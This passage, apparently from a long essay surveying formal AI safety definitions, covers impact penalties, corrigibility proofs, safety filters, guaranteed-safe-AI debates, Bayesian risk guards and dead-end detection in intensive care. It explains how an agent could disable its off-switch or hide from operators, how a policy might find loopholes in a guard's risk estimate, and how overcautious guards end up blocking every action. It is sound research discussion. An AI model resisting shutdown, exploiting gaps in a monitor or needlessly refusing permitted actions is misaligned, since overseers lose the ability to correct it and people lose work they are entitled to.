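The simplest test is whether one can return to an earlier state. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition needs only a home state, not a welfare function. It also classes the repeated gamble as unsafe. If exploration has a 5 per cent chance of being ended at each step, a policy that keeps taking the 10 per cent gamble has only about a one-in-three chance of getting home. For a society, however, the home state may be a bad one. A strict rule of return would forbid irreversible improvements, such as wiping out a mosquito that spreads malaria, as well as irreversible damage.

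Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main objective and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s,a) be the best attainable value of the i-th auxiliary goal after action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s,a) = sum over all i of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

and the agent maximises

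R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

where R is the main reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and Scale(s) is the sum of all the Q_i(s,∅). Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 12 and 8 after doing nothing and 13 and 3 after some action. The penalty is 1 + 5 = 6 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the action costs the agent about 0.2 of reward.

Turner and colleagues penalise the rise from 12 to 13 because an agent that is about to be switched off can raise its attainable values by preventing the shutdown. If only losses counted, the agent could hide from its operators without penalty, and they could no longer correct it.

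Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to do a task without causing damage, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Five auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, even though they were random and had nothing to do with the damage. The researchers infer that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to do almost anything one might want to do there.

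The version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch task. The penalty formula compares one action with one step of inaction, but disabling the switch mattered only a step later. The penalty was therefore 1 instead of the 250 that the full effect would have justified. Comparing longer sequences of events can correct this, but the agent then needs a model to predict them.

The method has two weaknesses as protection against ruin. First, it lowers the reward for a dangerous action but does not forbid it. If the 10 per cent gamble reduces every auxiliary value from 20 to 18, the penalty is only 0.067, and a large enough gain in the main objective will outweigh that. Second, it penalises a rescue because it counts the rescue as an impact. In a banking crisis, an auxiliary goal might have an attainable value of 3 if the machine does nothing and 9 if it saves the banks, which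 gives a penalty of 1.34. The rescue may still be worthwhile, but a hard limit on impact could forbid it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) closes the first gap by ranking objectives. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that success at the task cannot make up for violating any of the others. The fourth objective, having little impact, adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. It measures how much an action changes the expected values of the auxiliary goals, given what the agent believes.

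Turner and colleagues also compare an action with what would happen if the agent did nothing, while Nayebi compares it with a world that stays exactly as it is. Under Nayebi's baseline, letting the banks fail in the banking crisis would count as the larger impact, which seems right. But changes that would happen anyway would also count. Turner and colleagues rejected a similar baseline because it can penalise an agent for changes such as the movement of a clock's hands.

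Nayebi proves that an optimal agent with these objectives is corrigible in a one-round game with a human overseer. For games with many rounds, where the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, Nayebi gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.95, one of its factors is about 13 for 10 rounds and about 3,200 for 100. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, but checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

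Corrigibility does not ensure a good outcome by itself. Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible and do more harm than good, or be beneficial without being corrigible. Corrigibility preserves people's ability to step in, but they still have to notice the danger in time and know what to do.

The table shows how each definition handles the three cases, with ω = 15 and a 10 per cent risk of ruin per step in the gamble.

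| Definition | Blocks the repeated gamble? | Excludes the slow decline? | Excludes states with a missing rescuer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected V* of at least ω | no | only once V* is below ω | no |
| Probability limit for each action | yes, if the limit is below 10% | only once V* is below ω | no |
| Limit on the average of the worst outcomes | yes, if β is below 40% | only once V* is below ω | no |
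| Risk budget for the whole period | yes | yes, if the period is long enough | no |
| Viability kernel | yes, if every possible next state must be in it | yes | no |
| Backup policy with a risk budget | yes | yes | yes |
| Return to a home state | yes, if the required probability is high | yes, if the decline cuts off the way home | yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | no, it only adds a penalty | no, it only adds a penalty | no |

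## Why safety is easier to guarantee, and when the guarantee is empty

To apply any of these definitions, someone has to predict the effects of actions with an imperfect world model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose safe policies because they doubt that any realistic model is accurate enough for near-optimal ones. Four features of their safety theorem suggest that a society with such a model can guarantee safety more readily than near-optimality:

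1. The safety condition judges one action and assumes the best possible decisions afterwards, so the policy's own later mistakes do not add up.
2. The filter needs only a lower bound on the value of an action.
3. The filter works on any policy, whatever the policy's aims are.
4. The theorem holds for a world model of any accuracy.

All four are true, but each has a weakness, and the weakness of the last one can make the guarantee worthless.

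### Later mistakes

In the running example, errors of up to α in a near-optimal planner's estimates can add up to a loss of 40α over time. The filter compares a single estimate with a threshold, so the error counts only once. With ω = 10, a filter whose estimates are off by as much as 1 can still be useful.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses the same idea to design guardrails for AI agents. It defines the safe set as the internal states from which some best-effort policy can keep the agent away from failure. As long as the agent is in that set, some action keeps it safe, and the guardrail can take that action.

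Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter never takes over in this way, so the black-box policy makes the later decisions too, and its mistakes can still add up, as they do in the idle society. Safety can be guaranteed here despite larger errors because it only requires avoiding destructive states, not achieving near-optimal social welfare.

### One good plan is enough

Safety is easier to guarantee than near-optimality because a single acceptable way to continue is enough to show that an action is safe, while proving a policy near-optimal means ruling out that any other policy does much better.

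Guaranteeing safety can take far less searching than guaranteeing near-optimal welfare. Suppose a society's welfare is 0.6, and only one sequence of 27 yes-or-no decisions would raise it to 1 permanently. Any wrong decision leaves it at 0.6 forever. Missing the sequence reduces total discounted welfare by 8 × 0.95^26, or about 2.1, so a planner with a tolerance of 2 has to search for it among 134 million candidates. A planner checking only for safety at ω = 10 doesn't need to search, because welfare of 0.6 forever gives a discounted total of 12.

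Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter makes little use of this advantage, since it searches the same kind of tree as the near-optimal planner. Its only benefit is that a short look-ahead cannot make an estimate too high. A filter that evaluates one fixed plan, such as the caretaker government's, does not need to search.

An estimate can also be too high, so a plan that works in the model may fail in the world. Choosing the plan with the highest of several noisy estimates adds an upward bias. If two plans are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11, the higher estimate is 10.5 on average. The margin α has to cover both the model's error and this bias. With a single fixed plan, only the model's error remains.

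### Policies with unknown aims

The proof of the safety theorem does not depend on how the black-box policy chooses its actions. A society could therefore use a system that governs better than anyone can prove, and check only the actions it proposes. The near-optimality theorem does not allow this, because it covers only one particular planner.

However, the policy's aims matter if the filter has a flaw. Suppose the error in the world model is larger than estimated, and the filter wrongly allows one action in a thousand. A policy indifferent to these actions will rarely take one, but a policy whose aims favour them may take one whenever it can. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an open problem for the guard it proposes, because the agent may learn to find loopholes in the guard's estimate of risk.

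Testing does not easily reveal such flaws. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies guards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. If blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, records of the agent running without the guard may not show how the two behave together. A guard tuned on harmless data also needs an extra margin against an adversary.

Filtering an arbitrary policy doesn't ensure a useful result, either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to verify language-model agents, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a short period. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

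### When no action can pass

If the world model is poor enough, the margin α becomes so large that the filter blocks everything.

The point at which this happens follows from the filter's rule. An action passes only if its estimated value is at least γω + U_max + α. No estimate can exceed W_max, the highest possible long-run welfare, which is 20 in the running example. So nothing can pass unless

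γω + U_max + α ≤ W_max

Since U_max equals (1 − γ)W_max, this simplifies to

α ≤ γ(W_max − ω)

With ω = 18, α can be at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If the samples are perfect and the look-ahead is unlimited, α is just the model error term, 800√(d/2), where d is the model's largest KL divergence. That term is at most 1.9 only if d is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The table gives the limit for other thresholds. The last column expresses that limit as the largest error the model may make about a crisis whose true probability is 10 per cent.

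| Threshold ω | Largest α at which anything can pass | Largest KL divergence | Largest error in the crisis risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 percentage points |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 points |
| 15 | 4.75 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 points |
| 18 | 1.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 points |
| 19 | 0.95 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 points |

In the first row, where ω = 0, every action is safe by definition because welfare cannot be negative. But a model with a crisis risk of 5 per cent instead of 10 has an α of about 81, so the filter would block every action even at this threshold.

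The theorem still holds in that case, since a policy that takes no action counts as safe. Ray finds the same in guards for AI agents. One can certify a guard from a limited number of samples, whatever the quality of its risk scores, but the certified guard may block every action ("possibly via block-all").

These limits are also only necessary conditions. They assume a perfect society, where the best action is worth 20, and an estimate that does not fall short. If an action's true value is Q*, its estimate may be as low as Q* − α, so the action is sure to pass only if

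α ≤ (Q* − γω − U_max) / 2

If a society's best action is worth 16 and ω = 10, this gives α ≤ 2.75 and a divergence of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the model's error about the crisis must be no more than 0.2 percentage points.

### How much easier safety is

Comparing ω = 18 with ε = 2 is fair because both allow a perfect society to fall 2 short of the maximum. The near-optimality figures come from Berdoz and Wattenhofer's other theorem.

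| | Near-optimality | Some action can pass the filter | The best action is sure to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest KL divergence | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Largest error in the crisis risk | 0.004 points | 0.14 points | 0.07 points |
| Past cases needed to estimate that risk | 64 million | 44,000 | 180,000 |

The filter can work with a divergence about 1,400 times as large as near-optimality allows, or about 360 times as large if the best action must be guaranteed to pass. The first ratio is the square of 38, the value of 2γ/(1 − γ). This factor of 38 comes almost entirely from errors adding up to 40α under a near-optimal planner, and it is squared because the error in welfare grows with the square root of the divergence. The ratio is the same for any other threshold if ε equals 20 − ω.

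The filter also needs a shorter look-ahead than the near-optimal planner. With a perfect model and perfect averages, a search of depth H gives a perfect society an estimated value of 20 × (1 − 0.95^H). The threshold is 18.1 plus the theorem's allowance for limited look-ahead, 20 × 0.95^H. The estimate reaches the threshold at a depth of 60, or at 46 if the filter drops that unnecessary allowance. The near-optimal planner needs a depth of 144 if three quarters of the tolerance is reserved for other errors, or 117 if look-ahead can use all of it.

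These comparisons all use upper bounds from one set of proofs and assume a society in its best possible state. The bounds measure how much error each proof allows, which may differ greatly from how much a policy can tolerate in practice.

Lobel and Parr's better proof allows near-optimality with a divergence of up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Applying it to the filter raises the filter's limit too, to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ for some action to pass and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the best action to be sure of passing. The first is only four times the limit for near-optimality, and the second is slightly stricter.

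Most of the filter's advantage in model accuracy comes from the way Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove their theorems. Safety still has a real advantage in computation, because sampling errors add up over a near-optimal planner's decisions, while the filter needs only one good plan. Safety also lets a society choose a low threshold. A society that accepts ω = 10 can use a less accurate model than one that requires ω = 18.

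### What remains out of reach

The filter is still impossible to run as Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct it. With two actions, a perfect model, a panel of all citizens and δ = 0.05, the lowest level of the search tree needs more than 10^600 states to guarantee that the best action passes at ω = 18. Near-optimality needs 10^1,820, but both numbers are far too large to compute. The filter would become feasible only in a society without any randomness, where two actions over 46 steps produce about 70 trillion paths, compared with 2 × 10^43 over 144 steps.

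A deeper problem is that nobody knows the model's true error, and with a conservative estimate of it, the filter may allow nothing. Suppose an action has never led to a collapse in 100 recorded cases. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the records are compatible with any risk from zero to about 3 per cent. Whatever risk the model assigns to the action, its divergence from the truth could then be at least 0.011. That is nearly ten times the largest divergence at which the filter can allow any action, even at ω = 0.

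The divergence also measures only one kind of error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of outcomes, the execution of actions and later updates to the model. For example, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter takes the current state as given. If the official unemployment figures are wrong, the filter starts from the wrong state, and α does not account for that error.

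Safety is therefore "more readily" guaranteed only in a limited sense. A society can always have the guarantee if it does not underestimate its model's error, but with a poor model the filter keeps the guarantee by refusing everything, which leaves the society without a machine that can govern. This is still better than the near-optimal planner, which would keep making decisions with the same model and no guarantee.

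### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers in AI safety have had much the same argument about a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
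- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does not

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter fits this pattern, with ω as the specification and the planner as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to build accurate enough models of the world economy or of human users by hand. They suggest AI could help, for instance by writing models as programs that experts then check. For human behaviour, they recommend that the model list possible reactions without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check each one.

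This makes the model easier to trust, but fewer policies will pass the test. Suppose people may respond to a tax rise by working 0 to 20 per cent less, and the best attainable welfare afterwards ranges from 14 to 9. With ω = 10, the tax rise fails because the largest reaction would limit welfare to 9, even if hardly anyone expects that reaction.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most 1 per cent per step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for 45 steps with probability at least 0.99^45, or about 64 per cent. This is a sound way to avoid false confidence, but the guarantee can weaken quickly over the periods that matter to a society.

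Their second reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing for governments, which can ruin a society by accident without predicting anything well. Even a deliberate plan to do harm needs good predictions only about its own steps, while a guarantee needs them for every action the system might propose.

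The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it is a better reason to write the assumptions down than to call the result a guarantee.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends it further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. A sound model can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Her most ambitious example is a test for whether a virus can infect people. The test would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a whole body. She acknowledges that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

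A cautious model blocks doubtful actions, so it will block everything unless it can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A model that only places long-run welfare somewhere between 3 and 19 after any decision may be sound, but at ω = 10 it blocks every decision. Similarly, a model that cannot distinguish secure software from software with a hidden flaw would have to block all software.

The two sides differ most on this point. One commenter on Ammann's defence, who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be feasible without being empty. The commenter favours monitoring systems while they run, but says this would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Ammann's position is more modest than this suggests, since she treats monitoring as a second layer of defence in case the model is wrong. The system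 would switch to a more conservative policy when observations depart from the model's predictions.

She also says the approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on individual people, unless their differences average out in large numbers. By that criterion, it suits government decisions about small tax changes, where revenue depends on millions of separate choices, better than decisions about bank runs or wars, which can depend on a few people or on everyone reacting to everyone else.

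The proposal has recently moved further from government. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that, with current methods, such techniques cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme to develop them. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann, the programme's director, writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and its first area of application is cybersecurity.

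Those tools may make proofs much easier to produce, but a proof applies only to the model. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, accepts that AI will probably help with verification but argues that the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. This seems right for a society that wants to keep its long-run welfare above ω, because faster proof checking would not reveal how people will respond to a tax.

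### Learning which theory to fear

Bengio and colleagues partly address the problem of discrimination. Their guard uses data to identify the plausible theories of the world among many, instead of relying on one world model with a fixed error.

They compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The correct member may lose a vote, but a committee that always follows the member who predicts the most harm never underestimates the danger. The guard also considers each theory's posterior probability, which is how plausible the theory is given the data, to avoid following a theory that the evidence has almost ruled out.

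The more realistic version of the guard works with data from a changing world. It ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a chosen fraction, the cut-off, of the total for that theory and all the more plausible ones. It then adopts the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Here is an invented example with three theories about a banking reform:

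| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The banks are sound | 70% | 1% |
| Some banks are weak | 25% | 4% |
| The whole system is fragile | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average of the predictions is 4.7 per cent. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the guard discards the last theory and puts the risk at 4 per cent, while with a cut-off of 4 per cent it keeps that theory and puts the risk at 60 per cent. If the society accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent, only the guard with the 4 per cent cut-off blocks the reform.

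Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard never underestimates the true risk if the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's initial probability. If the three theories start out equally likely and δ is 0.05, the cut-off must be below 1.7 per cent. The guard then has to block the reform until the evidence reduces the last theory's share below the cut-off, when its risk estimate falls to 4 per cent.

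This improves on a fixed margin because evidence can make a refused action permissible, and because the bound applies to the probability of harm itself, not to an average that a good outcome can raise. But the true theory has to be on the list, and adding theories lowers each one's starting probability and makes the cut-off stricter. For a whole society, the list would be very long.

The guard's guarantee can also become empty. Bengio and colleagues tested the guard in a simple game with ten actions, where the player has to learn which actions give high rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The game also ends after 25 turns or if the guard rejects every action. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

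With a cut-off near zero, the guard rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cut-off near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At cut-offs in between, it performed about as well as a guard that used the weighted average. The game has 1,024 equally likely theories, so the proof requires a cut-off below about 0.00005 for 95 per cent confidence, which is so low that the guard rejects nearly everything.

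At higher cut-offs, the bound also held much more often than the theorem guarantees, which suggests that the theorem requires more caution than necessary. But a guard with a high cut-off usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, and its good overall record came from less dangerous actions.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They have no limit on how much the guard may overestimate a risk, because some theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions.

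### Guarantees that are not empty

Several papers from 2026 address the downsides of refusing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an AI system's prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by too much compared with saying nothing. A separate limit caps the total increase over the period of use.

On this measure, a system that never answers is perfectly safe, because never answering is the standard of comparison. According to the paper, this standard is not always appropriate. Where abstaining is itself risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default to fall back on. Abstaining is usually risky for a government.

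*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) goes further and proves that its guard seldom intervenes, so the agent's optimising policy chooses most of the actions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem includes no such result. The agent weighs many possible models of the world, including some with negative rewards. The guard intervenes when the best value the agent expects to attain falls to −1 or below, which the paper treats as a sign of "unknown unknowns". However, this condition is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether it holds, so the proof describes an ideal agent rather than one that somebody could build.

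Another way to avoid an empty guarantee is to replace the world model with experiments. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) consider programmes that help some people and harm others. If a programme benefits 60 per cent of a group and harms the other 40 per cent by the same amount, a policy that maximises average welfare applies it to everyone. Their method instead limits the probability that a new person receives the programme and is worse off as a result. With a limit of 5 per cent, the expected number of people harmed is at most 50 in every 1,000.

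For each person, the method tests the hypothesis that the measure would harm them, and applies the measure only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the measure, so the test uses observable substitutes from a randomised experiment. The guarantee holds for any finite number of participants and does not require an accurate model of outcomes. A more accurate model lets the policy help more people, and if the model converges to the truth as data accumulate, the policy approaches the highest welfare that the limit on harm allows.

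This guarantee can also be nearly empty. Jin and Egami point out that applying the measure to a random 5 per cent of people would meet the limit without any evidence. The advantage of their method is that good data reliably make it more useful, and that the data come from people who have experienced the measure.

However, it covers only a narrow class of decisions, in which the outcome has two possible values, each person's result doesn't depend on how others are treated, and new people come from the same population as the participants. A government could use it to decide who should get job training, but not to set interest rates, because the whole society experiences the same rate at once, which leaves no comparison group.

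## Learning what to avoid when the best action cannot be learned

Learning what to avoid seems more realistic than learning what is best when a machine has neither randomised trials nor a good world model. It then has to learn either from records of past decisions or from the consequences of its own actions. A government can run a randomised trial of job training because the worst result is mild, but nobody would approve a trial that gave random doses to dying patients or random laws to a country.

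### Dead ends in intensive care

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied this idea to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,881 died. At each four-hour step, doctors chose among 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

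Over 72 hours there are 18 such decisions and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ possible sequences. A learning algorithm can combine parts of different patients' histories, but identifying the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would turn out, including some that no doctor gave to a patient in that condition. Learning which treatments to avoid requires less evidence. If patients in a similar condition repeatedly died after a certain treatment, doctors have a reason to avoid it, even if nobody knows what would have worked best.

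The method gives each treatment a in each state s two scores:

- **Q_D\*(s,a)** is the best attainable value when death counts as −1 and everything else as 0. Its negative is the lowest probability of death that the best later care could achieve.
- **Q_R\*(s,a)** is the best attainable value when recovery counts as +1 and everything else as 0. It is the highest attainable probability of recovery.

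Both scores are estimates, so the second serves as a check on the first. If the first were exact, the second would be redundant. Neither uses discounting, so a death in three days counts as much as a death in four hours. Because the first score is a probability, a very good outcome cannot make up for a risk of ruin, as it can in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's average of V\*.

In a dead end, Q_D\* is −1 for every treatment. Elsewhere, Fatemi and colleagues limit how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

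π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D\*(s,a)

Suppose a treatment has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a 10 per cent chance of immediate death, and a further 5 per cent chance that the patient dies later despite the best care. Then Q_D\* is −0.45, and the policy may choose this treatment at most 55 per cent of the time. In general, if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

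This rule is more lenient than an action filter, since the doctor can still choose a treatment with an 80 per cent risk up to one time in five. It can also be impossible to follow. The doctor has to choose some treatment, so the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, but in a dead end every limit is zero. The rule can also fail before a dead end. If each of the 25 treatments leaves a 3 per cent chance of survival, the limits add up to only 75 per cent.

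### How reliable the warnings are

Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate both scores and tested them on 2,660 other patients who survived and 282 who died. They raised a red flag for a patient when the median Q_D over all treatments was at most −0.25 and the median Q_R was at most 0.75. They used the median instead of the best score because the treatment with the best score may have too little data.

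Among patients who died, the method classified more than 12 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death as detrimental, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. It also classified 2.7 per cent of these patients as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent.

Far more patients survived than died, so even with these very low false positive rates, many of the flagged patients may have survived. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived. The five survivors were certainly not in a dead end, but nobody can check whether the other eight were, because a death does not prove that every other treatment would have failed. Long-lasting flags are more informative. Of the patients who died, 32.6 per cent kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with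 0.5 per cent of the survivors.

It is also hard to tell whether a treatment caused the harm. The estimated scores began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors were sharply increasing fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead ends. But doctors also treat worsening patients more aggressively, so the illness could explain both the treatment and the death. Fatemi and colleagues leave this question to later work.

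Another problem with the records is that a patient's "death" is the last entry before an expected death, which includes cases where the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. A network could therefore learn to recognise the patients doctors gave up on, some of whom might have lived. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls copying past decisions a critical failure of such systems and argues that conventional benchmarks cannot detect the resulting hazards. It recommends moving from imitation to causal reasoning.

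Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its warnings. They say that even a red flag should not be read as a mathematical dead end or used to deny a patient treatment.

Later work by some of the same researchers found the original estimates too optimistic. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes and added a penalty that keeps the network from overrating treatments missing from the records. On 6,188 patients from a newer version of the same database, the new method warned about 10 hours earlier on average. It also separated patients who died from survivors more accurately, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.66 for the original method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is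 perfect.

The penalty alone raised the accuracy to 0.77, which suggests that the original method overestimated treatments that doctors had rarely tried. This weakens the claim that avoidance needs no data on untried options. Q_D\* assumes the best care after a given treatment, so an overrated later treatment can hide a dead end. Killian and colleagues' warnings also came earlier for survivors, so part of the improvement is earlier false alarms. The researchers make no causal claims and say that the method is not ready for hospital use.

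They used hourly data instead of four-hour averages. Fatemi and colleagues themselves cite evidence that interventions within 10 to 180 minutes of suspected sepsis save lives, and a four-hour step is longer than that. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) is about this choice of step length.

### Learning from recorded failures

Robots can learn to recognize dead ends in a similar way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a recovery policy and an estimate of danger on recorded runs, some of which ended in failure. When the estimated danger of the main policy's action is too high, the recovery policy takes over.

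They measure danger by what the recovery policy could still avoid, not by what the main policy would do. They compare the main policy to a learner driver who has gone off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous. If an expert is ready to take the wheel, the learner can keep practising on them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method keeps the system out of dead ends if nothing is random, the estimates are exact and failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end. The estimated danger is zero in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end. With γ = 0.95 and H = 10, that minimum is 0.63, so dead ends are easy to tell from safe states. With H = 100 it is only 0.006, and a small estimation error can make a dead end that leads slowly to failure look safe.

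Engineers can crash a simulated robot as often as they need to collect such data. A government has nothing comparable to 1,881 recorded deaths, because few societies have collapsed and those that did differed in many ways.

### Why trying everything is fatal

An agent without records has to learn from its own actions. Lattimore and Hutter's strong asymptotic optimality requires only that it eventually become optimal in any environment that a computer could simulate, whatever mistakes it made earlier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this requirement leads to disaster.

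Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes "no heaven", meaning that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability.

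One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world normally has many ways to do so. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen gives a patient that ability.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out some dangerous experiment but does so only ten times.
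2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that the eleventh experiment brings maximal rewards forever.
3. The agent never runs the eleventh experiment, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second world, it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1 for something clearly lower, and its shortfall never shrinks to zero.
5. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers the second world too. The agent must therefore repeat the experiment without end.

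If each experiment carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, one of them almost surely will.

Cohen and colleagues remark that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as one reason why researchers usually assume environments without traps. This assumption removes the problem from the mathematics, but real environments can still contain traps.

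The theorem concerns an agent that cannot rule out any computable world in advance, so it can never be sure that an untried action is not the best one. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. The theorem does not apply to Berdoz and Wattenhofer's near-optimal planner, which has a world model and only has to do well in one society.

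An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable worlds by their probability and maximises expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The paper also proposes an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, and it is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn from exploring. Otherwise it takes the action it believes is best. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has a limited amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

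In a simulated grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Only Mentee's exploration is guaranteed to be safe, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mentee can still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself while doing what it thinks is best. It would again compare well with the mentor "from the same position", because the mentor could not do any better from inside the trap. Mentee also has to start with a list of possible worlds and mentors that includes the true ones, and the ideal version would require enormous computation.

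### When both errors and questions become rare

A stronger guarantee would limit the probability of ever causing a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality one only learns whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. However, it can ask a mentor what to do.

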